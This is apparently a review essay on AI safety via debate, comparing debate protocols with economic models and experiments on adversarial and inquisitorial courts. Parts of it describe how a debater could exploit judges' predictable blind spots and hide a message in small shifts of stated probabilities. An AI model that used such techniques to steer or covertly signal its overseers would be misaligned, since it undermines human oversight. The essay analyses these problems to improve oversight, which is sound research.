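An argument is suitable only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, a single error is enough to invalidate the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

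Suppose the designers set the stakes for a ρ of 4, and Alice presents a *true* argument with 100 steps. If Bob admits that it is true, she collects the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. If he pretends that one unknown step is false, she can pick any step and show that his 99% estimate was too low, but he loses only 0.01, so he is better off pretending. The designers could set the stakes for a ρ of 100 instead, but the opening reward would fall to 1/10,000. Bob would need to keep η below that, and his work grows with 1/η², which would be more than 100 million.

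So prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false, and an honest prover has to look for a sturdier one. In code review, for example, Alice would have to provide so many tests that Bob would expect the program to work even though he doubted each test a little. The researchers defend this by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. A second condition, that the honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, may be harder to meet. It excludes the physicist who knows the answer mainly from experience.

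### A test with small models

The theorem describes what happens at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small language models to test whether training leads to this equilibrium. Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, and Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters. The players debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch.

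Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and she hardly changed from her starting model. In one transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to prove, and Bob gave every one of them a probability near 50%, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and they don't think small scale alone explains it. Their experiment can't establish this, because all three models were small and the largest had only 120 rounds of training. It is even weaker evidence about the theorem. A prover that cannot write coherent subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and one that barely changes in training hasn't reached any equilibrium. The game also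 wasn't zero-sum, because Guan and Hou trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts, not to minimise Alice's payoff. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. A better test would start with a prover that wins ordinary debates by obfuscation and check whether it stops obfuscating when Bob can respond with probabilities. The experiment does show that training with the theory's rewards is not enough to make the players learn.

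### Errors that a debater can predict

Even if Bob finds the false step, the judge has to recognise it as false. Random mistakes by judges do limited harm. If three people each answer a question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time, and a larger group will do better. Debaters can't exploit such mistakes because they can't foresee them. But if everyone makes the same mistake on a question, a group of any size will get it wrong, and a debater who knows this can lead the debate to that question.

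A low error rate gives little protection, because the debater can choose among arguments. Suppose the judge always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and Alice has 20 ways to argue for a false answer, each leading to a different question. If those questions are a random sample, there is a 64% chance that the judge will get at least one of them wrong, and Alice needs only one. People do make predictable errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric written to exploit common biases moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

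Predictable errors also threaten the most ambitious use of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, developers train an existing language model to be honest through debate, using rules that satisfy the conditions of the theory. As Elasky and colleagues point out, the argument depends on debate producing a reward that developers can trust. It also requires assumptions about obfuscated arguments, convergence (whether training settles where the theory predicts) and exploration (whether the model tries enough different behaviour for the reward to shape it). If judges share a blind spot, the reward is wrong in the cases that a debater has most reason to seek out, and more training would make the model better at finding the blind spot.

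### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In May 2025, Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to make debate depend less on such errors. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers on up to 1% of questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any 1% of questions.

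Bob can't list in advance every question on which he would overrule the judge, so Irving uses a frozen copy of him, called Cliff. Whenever a question would go to the human judge, the program running the debate first asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge's answer, then resets him so he can't adapt to earlier questions. It also gives Cliff a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many answers.

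In the ledger debate with an error-prone judge, Alice won by including the judge's misreading of one entry in her total. Under Irving's rule, Bob could overrule the judge on that entry and win. But he could also defeat a correct total by overruling the judge on an entry the judge had read correctly. The claim about the 90 drug studies is safer, since Bob would have to overturn at least 15 findings. As in prover-estimator debate, only arguments that can tolerate some error succeed.

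However, Bob may be able to overturn all 15, because his 1% is a share of every question that could come up, not just those in this debate. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the post. The questions that matter to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob's 1% could cover all of them and let him defeat even a well-supported claim.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. People who misjudge 1% of everyday questions may misjudge nearly all the questions that trained debaters lead them to. Developers can see which questions come up in trained debates, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions. Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure that rate when the correct answers are unknown. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger and more expert teams. Alternatively, developers could raise Bob's allowance until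 debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. They would then learn how much error they can guard against while keeping debate useful, but not how much error there is.

### When a jury helps and when it makes things worse

Another approach is to add judges, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the analysis shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argued that juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but that voting can amplify an error when jurors share a bias.

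The arithmetic behind this is old. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) links the case for panels to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that the jurors vote independently. If three such judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in another 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 6.4% plus 28.8%, or 35.2%. Larger juries widen the difference:

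| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |

A jury can therefore do well in testing and badly in debate. Suppose judges are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. On randomly chosen questions, a single judge is right 60% of the time and a jury of three about 64.5%. But if a dishonest debater always steers the debate towards the misconception, a single judge would be right 40% of the time and the jury only 35.2%.

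Jurors also lose much of their value when they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which compares AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies. For K judges, each with an error rate e and a correlation c between the errors of any two, it is

variance = e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls towards zero as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.5, it never drops below half the variance of a single judge, and nine judges reduce it only as much as 1.8 independent ones would. Diverse jurors should have a lower correlation, but developers would normally measure it on ordinary questions, and people who disagree about most things may still share the misconception that a debater has found. Carro and colleagues have since tested panels, with better results for people than for AI models.

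### What else a winning debate can convey

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a truthful debater, Alice, can use a debate for her own purposes even when her opponent, Bob, is competent and the judge reaches the correct verdict. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove that it is. She also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the debate is not about the cause. She can choose whichever evidence of the danger also hints at poor maintenance. Bob has no false statement to expose, and the judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the maintenance that no one has examined.

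Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in the 2023 protocol with cross-examination, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can dispute it. Both work from random samples, so the rules have to tolerate small differences between their figures. Alice can hide a message in that tolerance by raising every probability slightly if a hidden hypothesis is true and lowering every one slightly if it is false.

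How large a shift she can safely make depends on K, that protocol's measure of sensitivity to human judgement. If she keeps the shift below 1/(2,400K), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself ends in "yes". Each step reveals almost nothing about the hypothesis, but the total information revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. When K is 1 and the shift is as large as possible, the transcript reveals a substantial part of the information about the hypothesis after roughly six million steps, ignoring constant factors. The danger in this model is therefore greatest in very long debates.

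Alice doesn't need even these small inaccuracies when a question has several correct answers. Holland and colleagues describe a program that has to find any one of the many marked entries in a long list. It can search the first half slightly more often to signal one thing, and the second half slightly more often to signal another. Every entry it returns is correct, but the half it comes from carries information.

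A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a run of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a constant bias doesn't, so Bob can detect a bias half as large by looking at four times as many steps. With this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias exceeds the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. Longer runs take the judge more work to check. The rule also works only against a debater who keeps shifting numbers in the same direction. In the bridge debate, it wouldn't stop Alice from reporting each crack accurately but choosing which cracks to mention.

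## Economic models of advocates, investigators and judges

In the bridge debate, Alice could shape the judge's beliefs about the cause of the damage by choosing which cracks to mention. Economists have studied this kind of selection since the 1980s, usually with courts in mind. In their models, a judge must rely on parties who know more than the judge and care only about the verdict. Adversarial procedure works better than inquisitorial procedure in some models and worse in others, mainly because their assumptions differ about whether parties can forge evidence, what evidence costs, and how well the judge understands the parties' motives.

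### Parties who can hide evidence but not forge it

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, a party can withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it.

Suppose a court has to decide how much a builder owes a homeowner. The sum could be anything from $0 to $100,000, and the correct figure is $70,000. Both sides have all the documents and can prove any true statement about the sum, such as "at least $40,000". The judge is naive and awards the midpoint of the amounts that are still possible, without asking what either side has left out. If only the homeowner gives evidence, she proves that the builder owes at least $70,000, and the judge awards $85,000. If only the builder does, he proves that he owes at most $70,000, and the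 judge awards $35,000. If both give evidence, the judge awards $70,000, because the builder would gain by proving more if the award were any higher, and the homeowner would gain by proving more if it were any lower.

A sceptical judge could reach the right award by hearing only the homeowner. The judge knows that she has all the documents and wants a large award, so he assumes the lowest sum that her evidence allows. If she proves only "at least $40,000", she gets $40,000, so she proves "at least $70,000" and gets the right amount. But this works only if the judge knows what she could have proved. If a flood destroyed half of her documents and she can prove no more than $40,000, the judge awards her $30,000 too little.

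Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for competition to reliably bring out the truth before a naive judge: whatever the facts are, at least one party must want the judge to know them. The builder and the homeowner meet this condition because any mistake by the judge hurts one of them. Two drug companies arguing about whose painkiller is safer may not meet it. If both drugs damage the liver, neither company wants to tell a regulator who could ban both. AI debate with assigned sides has the same problem when both assigned answers are wrong, because neither debater gains by saying so.

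The result also requires that debaters have enough time to show everything, unlike those in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, and that no one can fake evidence. An AI debate meets the second requirement when the judge can repeat a calculation or confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not when a debater gives its own account of what experts believe.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, proves that an adversarial procedure, in which two parties each hide whatever hurts them, is strictly better than an investigation by a neutral judge. This holds even if the judge's investigation is on average as informative as the parties' knowledge. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines whom the judge rules against when neither party proves anything.

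In a simplified example, the plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. A judge who investigates alone finds conclusive evidence 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, so 80% of the verdicts are correct. Suppose instead that the judge only listens to the two sides. A plaintiff who is in the right can prove it 80% of the time, and a defendant who is in the right can prove it 40% of the time, so the average is again 60%. When neither side proves anything, the judge should rule for the defendant, because a plaintiff with a good case would probably have proved it. The verdict is then correct every time the defendant is in the right and 80% of the time when the plaintiff is, or 90% overall.

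In the working-paper version, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the more a party already knows, the more an improvement in its knowledge is worth. In the example, raising the defendant's chance of proof from 40% to 50% doesn't change the judge's accuracy, while raising the plaintiff's from 80% to 90% adds five percentage points. An investigating judge gains the same five points from any ten-point improvement.

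If both parties in the example had a 60% chance of proving a good case, the judge would learn nothing from their silence and the advantage would disappear. Two copies of one AI model are about equally skilled, but one may be defending an answer that is easier to prove. A debater arguing that a program has a bug needs only one input that makes it fail, while its opponent usually can't prove that no such input exists. If a capable critic can't find a failing input, the judge has good reason to think that the program works.

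Demougin and Fluet find that a passive court may need guidelines on which side bears the burden of proof to avoid inefficient outcomes, but that the guidelines are unnecessary if the court can take a more active part.

### One investigator or two advocates

Shin takes as given how much everyone knows. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get people to look for evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model, in which a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be reasons for A, for B, for both or for neither, and searching for either kind takes effort that the decision-maker can't observe. The evidence is hard to describe in a contract, so an investigator's pay can depend only on the decision.

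Suppose a minister may raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. Looking for reasons to raise it costs $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds half of the time, and so does looking for reasons to cut it. The minister changes the budget only if all the evidence points one way. If a single investigator makes both searches, these are the possible results:

| Evidence found | Chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
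| Only for a rise | 25% | Raise |
| Only for a cut | 25% | Cut |
| For both | 25% | No change |
| For neither | 25% | No change |

No combination of bonuses gets the investigator to make both searches. The budget changes 50% of the time after two searches, the same as after one, so a bonus for a change gives the investigator no reason to make the second. A bonus for leaving the budget alone is worse, because the investigator can earn it by doing nothing. Paying more for a rise than for a cut only affects which search the investigator makes.

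Two advocates solve the problem. One receives $4,000 if the budget rises and the other receives $4,000 if it falls. When both search, each has a 25% chance of winning, so each expects a bonus of $1,000, which just covers the cost of searching. The minister pays $2,000 on average, which equals the total cost of the two searches.

The case for advocates is weaker when evidence is rare. If each search succeeds only 20% of the time, the two pieces of evidence seldom cancel out, and one person will make both searches if the bonus for any change is large enough. Hiring one person this way would cost the minister about $2,670 on average, compared with $2,000 for two advocates.

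Beniers and colleagues add a second period of searching. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can no longer win and may stop looking, unless the minister also offers a bonus for keeping the status quo. An advocate can sometimes collect that bonus without working, so the minister has to overpay. If the advocates search one after the other, the minister can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first has found, which saves money but makes the process slower or less thorough. In proposer-critic debate, the critic likewise sees the solution before looking for its flaws, and the developers can reward it for moving the verdict from where the solution left it.

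AI developers who train on verdicts are in much the same position as the minister. They can see which side won, but not how hard a model looked for evidence against its own answer. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument strengthens Michael and colleagues' objection to a neutral AI investigator, because rewarding the investigator based on the verdict may not make it search for the truth.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014), advocates work harder than an investigating judge would, and the judge also learns from the advocates' silence. But advocates have to communicate their findings to the judge. Where this is difficult, a judge who does less research but sees the results directly may be more accurate.

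### When evidence is costly and parties can inflate it

The models so far count only correct verdicts or the investigators' pay. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, add up the harm from wrong verdicts and the cost of presenting evidence. The parties know the exact damages that one owes the other, but the judge knows only the distribution of such damages. In the simplest version, no one can lie. Each party decides whether to testify under the adversarial procedure, while under the inquisitorial one the judge decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both.

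Suppose damages average $100,000 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, and testifying costs $10,000. A party testifies only if the true figure differs from the average by at least $10,000 in its favor, since otherwise it gains less than it spends. In about 68% of cases both parties stay silent and the judge awards the average. An inquisitorial judge can't pick out the unusual cases. The choice is between awarding $100,000 every time and paying $10,000 every time to learn the truth. Emons and Fluet assume that the harm from an error grows with its square, so the total cost per case depends on how harmful errors are:

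| Harm from an error of $10,000 | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $3,600 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | $7,100 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $13,100 | $10,000 |

The adversarial procedure is cheaper when that harm is between about $4,000 and $34,000. The inquisitorial judge saves money below this range by hearing nobody and above it by always hearing one party. Emons and Fluet show that such a middle range exists for any cost of testifying.

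Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration. In the 2009 version of the paper, they find that under the adversarial procedure the parties still never testify together, and still stay silent when the true figure is close to the average. A plaintiff who testifies overstates the damages, and a defendant who testifies understates them. The judge expects this, works back from the claim to the true figure and awards that. A party who told the truth would lose out, because the judge would correct for an exaggeration that wasn't there.

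Exaggeration can reverse the comparison. An inquisitorial judge can order both parties to testify and average their claims. Each claim then has less influence, so each party exaggerates less. If exaggerating costs a lot and testifying otherwise costs little, the inquisitorial procedure is better however much accuracy matters. If exaggerating costs less, the pattern in the table returns, and the adversarial procedure is better only when accuracy is moderately important.

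This judge can recover the truth only because bigger lies cost more. An expert witness may charge more for a less defensible opinion, but a language model can write a false figure as easily as a true one. In an AI debate, the deterrent to lying has to be the risk that the opponent will expose the lie and the judge will believe the opponent.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when honest evidence is costly to present, each party may disclose less if it expects the other to disclose more, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off. If concealing or falsifying evidence is costly instead, one party's openness encourages the other's.

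### Rivals who spend too much

Critics of adversarial procedure, most prominently the economist Gordon Tullock, argue that it wastes money because both sides pay for the same inquiries and for evidence meant only to mislead. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) recounts Tullock's dispute with the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who defended the adversarial system because the people who pay for the litigation and gain or lose by it also control it.

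A simple contest illustrates the waste. Suppose two parties fight over $100,000, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium each spends $25,000, so the odds stay at 50–50 and together they have spent half of the value in dispute. If the judge's own inquiries decided half of the outcome, each party would spend only $12,500. In Parisi's model, spending also falls when the court gives more weight to evidence it gathered itself, and when it examines the parties' evidence more critically. He concludes that courts should rely more on the parties when a case matters widely to society, and less when litigation is expensive or the court is good at finding evidence itself.

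The contest also favors the richer side. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation. In an adversarial trial, the parties' wealth limits that spending, which can lead to poor justice and large inequalities.

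When the same AI model argues both sides with the same word limit, neither side has the advantage that a litigant with more money or a better lawyer has in court. Both sides still have an incentive to argue excessively, as Kenton and colleagues found before they capped the length of critiques.

### A biased juror and selected evidence

Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz point out that much of this literature concerns how the parties produce evidence, not how the court reaches its decision. A 1996 paper by Froeb and Kobayashi, which considers lay jurors who may be biased, is an exception. Parisi reports that Froeb and Kobayashi think critics overstate the problem of biased juries and neglect the value of evidence that opposing parties compete to produce.

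A hypothetical case shows why competition might help. Residents accuse a factory of polluting a river, and 70% of all possible water tests would support them. Each side pays for ten tests and shows the jury only the results that help its case. The residents show seven and the factory shows three. A juror who counts the results without suspecting that any were withheld will correctly conclude that 70% of the tests point to pollution. Each side hid its unfavorable results, but the other side's tests produced results of the same kind and the jury saw those.

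Now suppose the juror likes the factory and starts out as if four tests had already cleared it. The count is then tied at seven. If each side pays for 100 tests, the count becomes 70 for the residents and 34 for the factory. That is 67% for the residents, so the bias hardly matters. But if the factory pays for 30 tests and the residents can afford only ten, even an unbiased juror sees nine results for the factory and seven for the residents, and sides with the factory.

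The defence of biased jurors depends on equal resources, plenty of evidence and the kind of bias the juror has. More evidence can outweigh a juror's initial leaning, but it doesn't help a juror who misreads a certain kind of test, because the factory can pay for more tests of that kind. This kind of misreading is closer to the predictable error that an AI debater would exploit.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating a quantity. An inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample, while an adversarial court hears only the most favorable evidence from each side. If five estimates of some damage are $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $110,000, the average is $60,000. A judge who hears only the lowest and the highest and averages those two arrives at $75,000. But the parties usually have better information than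 a neutral court can gather, and Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither approach is always more accurate.

### Cross-examination and the right to answer it

Debate relies on each side testing the other's claims. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) finds that such testing makes verdicts worse unless the party being questioned gets a chance to respond afterwards. In its model, two parties search for evidence and choose what to disclose. They can't lie, but they can withhold evidence. After one party testifies, the other questions it to try to show that it withheld something. The questioning can't establish this for certain, and some parties that withheld nothing fail it.

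Suppose that in 100 cases the plaintiff has shown good evidence and the defendant has none, and that 60 of the plaintiffs are in the right. Without cross-examination, the judge rules for the plaintiff every time and makes 40 errors. The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail cross-examination, so he asks the harshest questions for which failing still leads the judge to rule against the plaintiff. The best result for the defendant is that 50 plaintiffs fail, half of them in the right, which leaves the judge just uncertain enough to rule against all 50 and make 25 errors. The judge rules for the 50 who pass, 15 of whom are in the wrong. The total is still 40 errors, but 25 of them now hurt plaintiffs who deserved to win.

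The verdicts get worse because both parties expect this and search less for evidence. Plaintiffs spend less on the search because they win less often, and defendants can attack the plaintiff's evidence without finding any of their own.

Common-law courts usually let a witness's own lawyer ask further questions after cross-examination, a step called redirect examination. Suppose redirect restores the judge's trust in 20 of the 50 failed plaintiffs, 14 of them in the right and six in the wrong. The judge now wrongly rejects 11 plaintiffs and wrongly accepts 21, for a total of 32 errors. Fluet and Lanzi prove that cross-examination and redirect together get as much as possible out of the plaintiff's testimony, given the evidence the plaintiff has gathered. Questioning by the court can serve the same purpose. But the plaintiff still wins less often than before and has less reason to gather evidence,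 so the overall effect depends on whether the gain from testimony outweighs the loss of evidence.

A proposer-critic debate that ends with the critique resembles cross-examination without redirect. The extra rebuttal round that Kenton and colleagues tried corresponds to redirect. The analogy is imperfect because Fluet and Lanzi's judge knows exactly how often honest witnesses fail, and an AI judge may not.

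### What counts as a reply

The rule for judging a reply can matter as much as the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a dispute over whether education has improved in most of five cities: Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Both debaters know the facts about all five. Each can only present true evidence that helps its own side, and the judge has time for just two pieces. Each city can have improved or declined, so there are 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of them lead the judge to the wrong conclusion under each rule:

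| Rule | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two helpful cities | 10 |
| One debater wins by showing two helpful cities from the same region | 4 |
| Both debaters name one city at the same time, under the best rule for comparing them | 5 |
| The second debater must answer with a city from the same region | 7 |
| The second debater must answer with a city from the best possible list of replies | 3 |

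"Region" here means either the Far East (Bangkok and Manila) or everywhere else. Under the rule with three errors, the judge fixes in advance which replies defeat which arguments. If the cities are numbered 1 to 5, only city 2 defeats city 1, only 3 or 5 defeats 2, only 4 defeats 3, only 2 or 5 defeats 4, and only 1 or 4 defeats 5. Cities 1 and 3 do not defeat each other, although they are equally good evidence. If a debater answers city 1 with city 3, the judge can infer that city 2 did not support that debater's side.

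People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv which city would best answer bad news from Bangkok. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any of the other three cities. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. However, a rule that demands a reply from the same region, the kind people find most natural, leads to more than twice as many errors as the best list.

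The best list would be hard to use outside the example, because real disputes seldom have a fixed set of considerations that a judge could number beforehand. Changing what the debaters may say helps more. If one debater must name three cities that support its side, and the other wins by proving that one of them doesn't, the judge never errs and has to check only one city. The ledger debate works the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein set this idea aside because they wanted to study arguments and replies, but AI developers can adopt it.

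### Which assumptions favor which procedure

Developers can design an AI debate to meet some of these assumptions, such as equal resources. They have less control over whether the judge can recognise false evidence or guess what a debater has left out.

| Assumption | Procedure it favors | Does AI debate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No one can forge evidence, and the parties want opposite verdicts (Milgrom and Roberts) | Adversarial, even with a naive judge | Only where the judge can check the evidence |
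| Parties can inflate evidence at great expense, and testifying is otherwise cheap (Emons and Fluet) | Inquisitorial, with both parties heard | No, because false claims are as cheap to write as true ones |
| The judge is sceptical and knows what a party could have shown (Milgrom and Roberts) | Neither, since one party may be enough | Rarely, when the debaters know much more than the judge |
| The parties have equal resources (Demougin and Deffains) | Adversarial; unequal wealth can favor inquisitorial | Yes, if one model argues both sides under the same limits |
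| Rewards depend only on the verdict (Dewatripont and Tirole) | Adversarial | Yes, when developers train on verdicts alone |
| Parties can answer cross-examination (Fluet and Lanzi) | Adversarial with cross-examination, if the parties still gather enough evidence | Only if the rules allow a rebuttal |

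## Experiments and natural experiments on human courts

Economic models can favor either procedure, depending on their assumptions about the parties and the judge. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested some of those assumptions on people. Most of this work has taken place in laboratories, where researchers can decide in advance what the truth is and who knows it.

### Why comparing countries settles little

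Comparing the courts of two countries, such as Germany and the United States, can't show how much a court's accuracy depends on who questions the witnesses, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, notes that American parties can agree to keep a fact out of a case, that each side collects its own evidence and is reluctant to share it, and that the rules of evidence exclude much that a continental judge would hear. Murray (1998), in *A Comparative Law Experiment*, adds that the laws themselves and the legal cultures differ.

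Saks (1988) points out in *Enhancing and Restraining Accuracy in Adjudication* that a court has nothing outside the trial against which to test its findings, whereas geologists can find out whether there is oil where they predicted it and physicians can check a diagnosis with an autopsy. Researchers therefore can't count a court's mistakes, and often measure agreement instead. In one set of American civil trials, judges said how they would have decided cases that went to a jury, and their answers matched the jury's verdict 79% of the time. If judges and juries were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, each would be right about 88% of the time. But a judge and a jury who hear the same misleading witness will tend to make the same mistake, and then their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy.

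In 1997, Murray had Harvard Law School students conduct trials of the same simulated car accident under American and German procedures, to try to remove the differences between countries. Both trials used the same witnesses and fact-finders and applied American law. But the lawyers in the American-style trial started with a full file that included the other side's witness statements, while those in the German-style trial had only their own client's material and public records. Murray draws no conclusion about which procedure is better, because the experiment covered only one simple case.

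### Two speakers before a biased judge

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the first well-known series of experiments, at the University of North Carolina. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), they and Allan Lind tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that opposing advocates keep a judge from making up his mind too early.

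College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight. They had to decide whether a man who was attacked had used more force in fighting back than self-defence allowed. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was lawful and 25 that it was not. In the adversarial version, one student read the prosecution's statements and another read the defence's. In the inquisitorial version, a single student read all 50, still sorted into the same two groups. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty.

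The number of speakers made no significant difference among judges without this expectation. Biased judges found the defendant guilty significantly more often when they heard everything from one person. The gap was widest partway through, when those judges had heard only the statements against the defendant.

Damaska accepts these results but thinks that "the researchers promised one thing and delivered another." Inquisitorial procedure centers on a judge who questions witnesses, but the judges in both versions only listened. They also had no reason to doubt the statements, which were therefore closer to two lawyers' closing arguments than to evidence. Because the facts were evenly balanced, the case had no correct verdict, and the biased judges who convicted may have been right. A procedure that makes judges less willing to convict will reduce false convictions, but it may increase total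 mistakes by letting more guilty people go.

Damaska proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact a viewer could observe, and show the film to people who would then serve as witnesses. In some trials, two lawyers would prepare and question the witnesses before a silent judge. In others, the judge would question them. Each judge would submit a list of findings, which the researchers would check against the film. Many experiments on AI debate likewise use questions whose answers the researchers already know.

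He expected both procedures to have drawbacks. A judge who leads the questioning has to form a theory of the case early, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. Lawyers who rehearse their witnesses can alter what the witnesses remember, and cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful. Thibaut and colleagues had the judge's bias in mind, but their experiment couldn't measure it because none of its judges investigated anything.

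### How hard advocates search when the facts are against them

The same group later studied the advocates in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case. They told half to advance one party's interests and tied part of their pay to the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and paid them the same whatever the result. Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case with points, which they wanted to save, and each fact took more points than the last. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would help the student's side. Students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

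Defenders of adversarial procedure say that partisan lawyers dig harder. In this experiment they did so only when most of what they found was bad for their client. These are the average numbers of facts that the students bought:

| Share of facts that help the advocate's side | Partisan advocates | Neutral advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

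Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Lind and colleagues attribute it to partisans with weak cases, who had to keep buying facts to collect enough helpful ones to have a chance. Neutral advocates could stop once they felt confident about the case, and so could partisans who were already ahead.

The extra searching changed the balance of the facts the judge heard but didn't increase their number. Opposed pairs of partisans presented 18 or 19 different facts on average, and neutral pairs about 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Neutral pairs presented the facts in almost exactly the proportions in which they had found them. When the facts were split 25–75, partisan pairs presented them as about 36–64.

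The purchases account for nearly all of this shift. Partisans who faced another partisan bought 27.5 facts when the evidence was against them, about seven of which helped their side. Those with the evidence in their favor bought 17, about 13 of which helped. If both had shown only the helpful facts, the judge would have heard about seven for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, a split of 35–65. In the hypothetical river dispute, selective presentation left the proportions intact because the residents and the factory ran the same number of tests. Here the side with the weaker case bought more facts, which made its case look stronger than it was.

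Lind and colleagues see some merit in this. The first facts anyone finds may be unrepresentative by chance, and neutral advocates would pass that error on to the judge, while a partisan whose first facts are unfavorable will keep looking. But they concede that when the original split is accurate, the judge never learns how strong the better case is. A judge who only has to say which side has more support would still get it right at 36–64, but one who has to say how strong the evidence is, or who convicts only on overwhelming proof, could be misled.

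The distortion was worst when one advocate was partisan and the other neutral. An even split became 60–40 in the partisan's favor, and a 75–25 split became 88–12. Lind and colleagues suggest that this mixture suits a legal system meant to favor one side whatever the evidence, such as the defendant in a criminal trial.

### Who knows about the hidden fact

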